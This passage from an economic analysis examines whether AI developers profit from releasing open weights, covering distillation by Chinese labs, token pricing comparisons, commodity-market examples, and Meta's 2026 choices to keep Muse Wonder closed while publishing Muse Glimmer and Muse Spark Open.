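If an imitator has a 1% chance of departing from its teacher's behavior at each step, the chance of at least one departure is about 10% over ten steps and 63% over a hundred. After a departure, the imitator faces situations the teacher's examples don't cover, so its errors tend to build up. By contrast, a model that has practiced on its own attempts has learned to recover from its mistakes. Developers also make copying harder by hiding the reasoning behind their models' answers. Taboga considers the question unsettled. K3's strong results on long programming tasks suggest that Moonshot did a good deal of reinforcement learning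 itself, though it may have used Claude's answers to get started.

The developer of the first AGI would have no better model to copy, and it would also lack the broader advantage of following others. Lambert argues that catching up costs less than inventing the next approach, because a follower can see what already works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimated that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, combined. K3's release is therefore poor evidence that a company would give away an AGI after paying the full cost of inventing it.

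Chinese labs could still build a leading model. They have made real advances of their own, and Lambert notes that a model can outperform the teacher model it learned from. But they can afford these releases because following the leaders is cheap, and the first company to reach AGI wouldn't have that saving.

A follower might still publish an AGI some months after a closed company built one. At the lags in the table, the leader would have perhaps four to seven months alone. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 warns against using such figures to predict the future. They measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level depends partly on how much the leader speeds up its research with its own AI, and an AGI could speed it up a great deal.

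### Free weights still cost money to run

Thompson argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can stay profitable even if models as good as theirs are free to download. Downloading the weights saves a company the cost of research but not the cost of inference, which rises with every sale.

AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text often shorter than a word. K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, 40% and 50% less than GPT-5.6 Sol's $5 and $30. But K3 uses more tokens to reach an answer, which Thompson thought made its price advantage "moot". The measurements mostly support him. Taboga reports that running the Artificial Analysis index cost $2,437 with K3, 29% less than the $3,443 it cost with Sol, while The Decoder put K3's cost per task at about $0.94, similar to Sol's. K3 also produced its output at less than half Sol's speed.

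Customers want a correct answer, and if several models can supply it, the answer becomes a commodity even though the tokens are not. Thompson uses an example with three suppliers to show who makes money in a commodity market. Each supplier can produce 10 units, and a unit costs A $10, B $15 and C $20 to make. Buyers want 25 units at a price of $20. They need some of C's output, so the price can't fall below C's cost. A sells 10 units at a profit of $10 each, B sells 10 at a profit of $5 each, and C sells 5 at no profit. C also has to pay for research and equipment, so it eventually goes bankrupt.

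Thompson believes that Anthropic and OpenAI are in A's position. They can spread the cost of their equipment over more customers, their models need fewer tokens, and they have usually spent months cutting the cost of a given level of ability before anyone else reaches it. In his view, Chinese models look cheap only because the chip shortage lets the American companies charge far more than their costs. He also expects customers to stay with products they know, such as the coding tools Claude Code and Codex.

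His argument depends on what it costs to serve a model, but he gives no figures for any company. Some prices are evidence against it. AISI calculated that, on tasks both models always solved, DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at list prices and Anthropic's older Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. DeepSeek may have been selling at a loss, and it raised its prices in August, but it is hard to attribute such a large difference entirely to Anthropic's markup.

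Extending Thompson's example shows how free weights could still hurt A. Suppose new companies download an open model and offer 10 more units at a cost of $15 each. There are now 30 units available at $15 or less. If buyers want no more than that, the price falls to $15, C sells nothing and B breaks even. A's profit halves from $100 to $50. If A spends $70 on research, its $30 gain becomes a $20 loss. To earn its earlier profit at the new price, A would have to sell 20 units. Thompson expects something like this growth in sales, because he thinks demand for inference will grow much faster than the cost of training.

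### Do open weights cap the price?

The analyst Nick Patience stresses the fall in price, writing in *Edition 15* (2026) that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price". A customer who could switch to a free model has a reason to refuse a high price for a closed one, even without switching.

Vercel runs a gateway that passes developers' requests to many different models. Open-weight models processed 56% of the gateway's tokens in August 2026, up from 36% in July and less than 10% in December 2025, according to *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). They accounted for only 14% of estimated spending. Closed models accounted for the other 86% with 44% of the tokens, so customers spent about 7.8 times as much per token on closed models as on open-weight ones.

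Closed tokens cost nearly eight times as much as open ones, so open models can hardly be capping the price of all AI. They seem to cap it only for work that both kinds of model do well, while customers keep paying more for the hardest tasks. An AGI's developer could presumably charge that premium until an open model could do the same work. Vercel's customers can switch models more easily than a company with a long contract, so open models probably have a smaller share of the whole market than they have on Vercel.

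So far the leading closed-model companies have kept growing. Taboga reports that weekly use of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on OpenRouter rose almost fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026, even as their share fell from 64% to 23%. Patience reports that Anthropic told prospective investors its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%.

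Investors seemed to think K3 would hurt other Chinese developers most. Shares in Z.ai's parent, Zhipu, fell 35% in the days around the launch and MiniMax's fell 17%, while contracts that track the expected value of OpenAI and Anthropic fell 5% and 2%. Taboga cautions that other news moved markets in the same days, but the pattern fits the view that a free model does the most harm to companies that have a similar model and little else to sell.

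### Who would pay for the next frontier model?

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" in a post about K3. Lambert agrees with this claim, arguing that strong free models reduce closed companies' profits and lower investors' expectations. Those companies then have less income and outside funding to spend on the next model, so progress at the frontier slows. Lambert doubts that the effect is large enough to ruin OpenAI or Anthropic, and he welcomes a slower pace because it leaves more time to solve the problems that new abilities bring. Free models would hurt Ball's employer, but Lambert describes him as personally supportive of them.

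Some Americans regard the Chinese releases as economic warfare against US investment in AI, a view that mtslive reports and finds unconvincing. This would be dumping, or selling below cost to drive competitors out of business. Moonshot's K3 fits that description poorly. At $15 per million output tokens, it cost more than three times as much as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and about 17 times as much as DeepSeek V4. Moonshot gave away the weights, but the price of its service suggests that it needed the revenue.

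The history of Linux and other open-source software offers some reassurance. In the 1990s, software companies feared that free substitutes would wipe out their profits. Taboga recalls that free web-server software instead helped create the commercial internet, which increased demand for paid databases and cloud computing. Microsoft, once openly hostile to Linux, came to support it on its own cloud.

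But the companies whose main product became free did lose money, and an AI developer that mostly sells access to its model is in their position. Many companies share the cost of Linux, but a single company must risk billions of dollars on a frontier model before it has anything to sell, and then do so again for the next generation. If free copies arrived before that company recovered its costs, it would have less reason to build the next model, and the developers who follow it would have less to learn from.

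## Meta keeps its best model closed and gives away a lesser one, August to December 2026

In April 2026, a week after Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model, Ben Thompson argued in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* that Meta should publish the weights. His argument starts from the shortage of computing capacity.

AI chips cost so much more than the electricity they use that nobody leaves them idle. Thompson therefore thinks the cost that matters is opportunity cost, or what the same chips could have done instead. His example is Microsoft, whose cloud business, Azure, grew more slowly than investors expected because Microsoft kept many of its new chips for its own products. Microsoft's finance chief said Azure would have grown by over 40% if it had received all the chips that came online in the previous two quarters.

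OpenAI faces a similar choice. Businesses pay well for agents, AI systems that work through long tasks on their own and use a great many tokens. But OpenAI can't serve those businesses with the chips it uses for ChatGPT's consumers. Meta had no cloud or enterprise business, so Thompson reasoned that it could serve consumers without giving up such sales. It already had advertising to pay for the service.

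Publishing Muse's weights would then force OpenAI and Anthropic to charge less, because customers could use Muse instead. They would also face more competition for chips from the companies running Muse. With less money and fewer chips, they would find it harder to keep serving consumers, and Meta could take over that market.

Parts of this were doubtful even in April. Meta did have another profitable use for its chips, improving its feeds and ads. It also buys huge numbers of chips, so if free models increase demand for them, Meta pays more too. Thompson himself wrote that Muse Spark was not state of the art, which limits how far a free copy could push down the price of better models.

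### Meta starts selling access

On July 9, Meta began charging for API access to Muse Spark 1.1, the first time it had charged businesses for one of its models, according to Quartz (2026). The price was $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. Zuckerberg said this was roughly a quarter of what Anthropic and OpenAI charged for comparable models, and that other labs' pricing "is very extreme and has very high margins". *Meta Sparks A Price War* cites measurements by Artificial Analysis in which only one similarly capable model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, cost less to run.

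Meta could now lose sales by publishing its weights, which weakens Thompson's premise. The low price also gave Meta another way to squeeze its rivals' margins, with advertising revenue covering the difference. But Meta has to run every API request on its own chips, while other companies supply the chips for an open-weight model. If chips are as scarce as Thompson thinks, publishing the weights is the cheaper way to start a price war.

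Meta also collects data through its API by offering a large discount to customers who let it train on their prompts and the model's answers. Tunguz puts the discount at $1.24 per million tokens, or about $12 a month for someone who uses 10 million tokens in that time, and thinks this exchange "solves the business model for American open source". But it can work only for people who use an open model through its developer's API, because the developer gets no data from those who download the weights and run them elsewhere.

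### The August essay and Muse Glimmer

On August 10, Zuckerberg announced in an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". Most of his reasons were political. He thinks superintelligence would be dangerous in the hands of a few companies or governments, and that people are safer when many of them have capable AI and can keep one another in check. He also wants the United States and its allies to lead in open models, which he expects to account for much of the world's AI use. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay's roughly 6,500 words and none of "advertising", although Meta had made $59.36 billion from advertising in a single quarter.

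Zuckerberg wrote much less about how Meta would make money. He promised free versions for billions of people and an auction where people can bid for more computing power. Meta can offer both without publishing any weights. His clearest commercial claim is a reason to keep them private. He wrote that competitors copy innovations within months but people always want the most advanced model, so "maintaining even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". He was discussing America's lead over other countries, but the same reasoning applies to Meta's lead over other companies.

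Some of the political requests would also help Meta's business. Zuckerberg asked the government to ease the restrictions on training data that American developers face and to protect distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Patience (2026) pointed out in *Meta Reopens Its Models* that Meta had a commercial interest in this principle because it uses distillation itself. But a company can distill its own models without anyone's permission, so the protection would be worth more to Meta if it wanted to learn from its rivals' models.

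The same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark. It runs on a Mac or on a PC with a single consumer graphics chip. Meta published it under the Apache 2.0 license, which permits almost any commercial use and, unlike Llama's license, has no special rule for the largest companies.

Patience thought giving away Glimmer cost Meta almost no revenue, because Meta was unlikely to sell much access to a model of that size when Google, Alibaba and Mistral already offered free ones. Meta does give up the data it would have collected from API customers, which matters because it wants to build a personal agent. Rivals can also use Glimmer to help train their own models.

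In return, Meta doesn't pay for the computing when people run Glimmer on their own machines. Patience also saw a way around Apple and Google. An always-on agent needs access to files, calendars and whatever is on the screen, and the two companies reserve much of that access on phones for themselves. Personal computers are more open. This is the gatekeeper argument Zuckerberg made in 2024, applied to agents, but Glimmer only partly solves the problem for Meta. Someone who downloads it isn't using Meta's assistant, and Patience expected computer makers to be slow to build a free model into their products when nobody would support it or take responsibility for its mistakes.

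Meta also promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched five days earlier with closed weights and no mention of openness. This was more likely a plan that Meta hadn't yet announced, though Patience read it as a sudden reversal, probably in response to something. Meta had said in April that it hoped to open later versions of Muse, and *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg had published an opinion piece on the same themes in July.

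Accounts differ on why Meta became keen on openness again in the summer of 2026. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* points to demand from businesses, which faced surging costs for running AI and wanted control over their models. In *Meta's Open Weight Whiplash*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler thought Meta's competitive position mattered more. Chinese developers had shown that a cheap model close to the frontier could attract American companies, and no American company was publishing one. He doubted that Zuckerberg would have said much about openness if Meta had been in the lead.

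### Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open

Meta's next big model was codenamed Watermelon. Siegler also guessed that if it was as good as the best models from other companies, Meta would keep its weights private and openly release another Muse model distilled from it.

On October 12, Meta released Muse Wonder, which it called its first frontier model. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes the model as especially good at remembering what users tell it and at working through long tasks. Meta kept it closed and offered it through the API and through Muse Code, its coding tool. A stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, was available only to Muse Code subscribers.

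Wonder cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to SnipVote's *Meta releases its first frontier model, Muse Wonder* (2026), an automated summary of a TechCrunch report. The output price was nearly five times that of Spark 1.1 in July, and about what OpenAI and Anthropic charged for some of their models. Meta moved closer to its rivals' prices once it had a model that could compete, after undercutting them while its model was weaker than theirs.

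Three days later Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them, about 5%, for each token, which makes it much cheaper to run than its size suggests. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) said the model could run on two Mac Studio desktops, which together hold about a terabyte of memory. Most users would presumably use it through one of the hosting companies that offered it from the first day.

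If Watermelon was Wonder, Siegler was right that Meta would keep it closed. But he seems to have been wrong about distillation, because Spark Open is almost certainly Muse Spark 1.2, the model Meta had promised to open two months before Wonder came out. The announcement gives no version number, but the file name of its artwork includes "muse-spark-1-2-open-weights". Meta does intend to use Wonder to develop specialized models, but it described these as models for people who use Muse, its personal agent. Siegler came closer with his guess, in the same post, that Meta would sell access to a model first and publish the weights after it had been out for a while.

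Meta launched Spark 1.2 on August 5 and published Spark Open 71 days later, on October 15. By then Spark Open was at least two steps behind Meta's best model, since Meta had already listed Spark 1.3 on its developer site in late August. Meta gave Spark Open extra safety training before publishing the weights, so it isn't exactly the model customers had been paying for.

#### Why a delay can pay

A company can sell access to a model first and publish it later, although the release test compares the two as alternatives. Suppose, with invented figures, that a closed model earns a profit of $100 million in its first month, and that this falls by 30% each month as better models appear. The model would earn about $333 million in total, including $170 million in the first two months. Suppose also that publishing the weights ends those profits but is worth $200 million to the company in cheaper software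 and weaker rivals.

The company would get $200 million by publishing at once and $333 million by never publishing. It would get the most, $370 million, by selling access for two months and then publishing. The advantage of waiting depends on the benefits of release lasting longer than the profits from selling access. If outsiders lose interest in a two-month-old model and publishing it is worth only $150 million, the total falls to $320 million, and the company would do better never to publish.

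A delay also reduces the harm from rivals, because they get a model that its developer has already improved on. This works for a company that releases a better model every few months. But the developer of an AGI that nobody else could match would have much less reason to publish it after 71 days, because its profits from selling access would not have started to fall.

#### The license and the savings

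Meta released Spark Open on stricter terms than Glimmer. Its Muse Model License sets some commercial conditions but lets "many developers" use the model without paying. "Many" implies that some companies have to pay or negotiate, as the largest companies did with Llama. Meta put the looser license on a small model that competes with several free ones, and kept some control over a large model that a cloud company might resell.

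There is still little evidence of the savings Zuckerberg hoped outsiders would bring. Meta shipped Spark Open with custom kernels, small programs that carry out the model's basic calculations on a chip. Some ran almost four times as fast as before, but on one AMD chip the whole model ran only 3% faster, because a kernel speeds up only its own part of the work. Since the kernels came with the release, even that 3% gain didn't come from outsiders working with the released weights.

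### Earnings, and money from the models

Meta reported on October 21 that its third-quarter revenue had risen 26% from a year earlier to $64.6 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Capital expenditures rose much faster, from $19.4 billion to $34.9 billion. Meta also raised the low end of its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion, making the range $135 billion to $145 billion. Its free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs and capital spending, fell to minus $2.1 billion from $10.6 billion a year earlier.

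Investors reacted better to this than to Meta's spending plans a year earlier. Gerut reported that Meta's stock rose more than 5% in after-hours trading, while Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, reported 2.9%. The two probably checked the price at different times, since MarketWatch's *Meta's stock rises as investors glimpse an opportunity* (2026) describes an early jump of over 4% that shrank to 2%.

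According to MarketWatch, investors were interested in Muse, the personal agent Meta had launched in August. Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts. More than a quarter of users shopped through it, and their average purchase was over $200. These numbers are promising for a new product but small for Meta. If 2.5 million people each made one $200 purchase, they would spend $500 million, and a hypothetical 5% commission would bring Meta $25 million.

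Neither Gerut nor Veiga gives a figure for revenue from selling access to models. That revenue would have to reach $646 million a quarter to make up 1% of Meta's total. At Wonder's reported price, Meta would have to sell about 32 trillion output tokens a quarter to reach that amount, ignoring income from input tokens.

On the day of the results, Patience wrote that Meta had "one model to sell and one to give away" and made no money directly from either. That is too strong if he meant revenue, because Meta charges for Wonder. He argued more convincingly that Wonder would earn little because Meta has no cloud business or enterprise sales force to sell it through, and many potential customers will find Spark Open good enough. In April, Thompson had treated the lack of an enterprise business as a reason to publish. Once Meta wants to sell to businesses, that lack makes its free model a more serious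 competitor to Wonder.

Zuckerberg seems to expect the money to come from the agent. On the October earnings call, he said Meta planned to make Muse ten times as efficient with computing power within a year and hoped for large profits within several years, according to Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026). If that works, Meta can afford to earn little from selling access to its models. But the efficiency gain would also make outside help less valuable. It would cut the cost of the same work by 90%, so the 10% that Zuckerberg once hoped outsiders would save Meta would be worth only 1% of the original bill, unless people used Muse much more.
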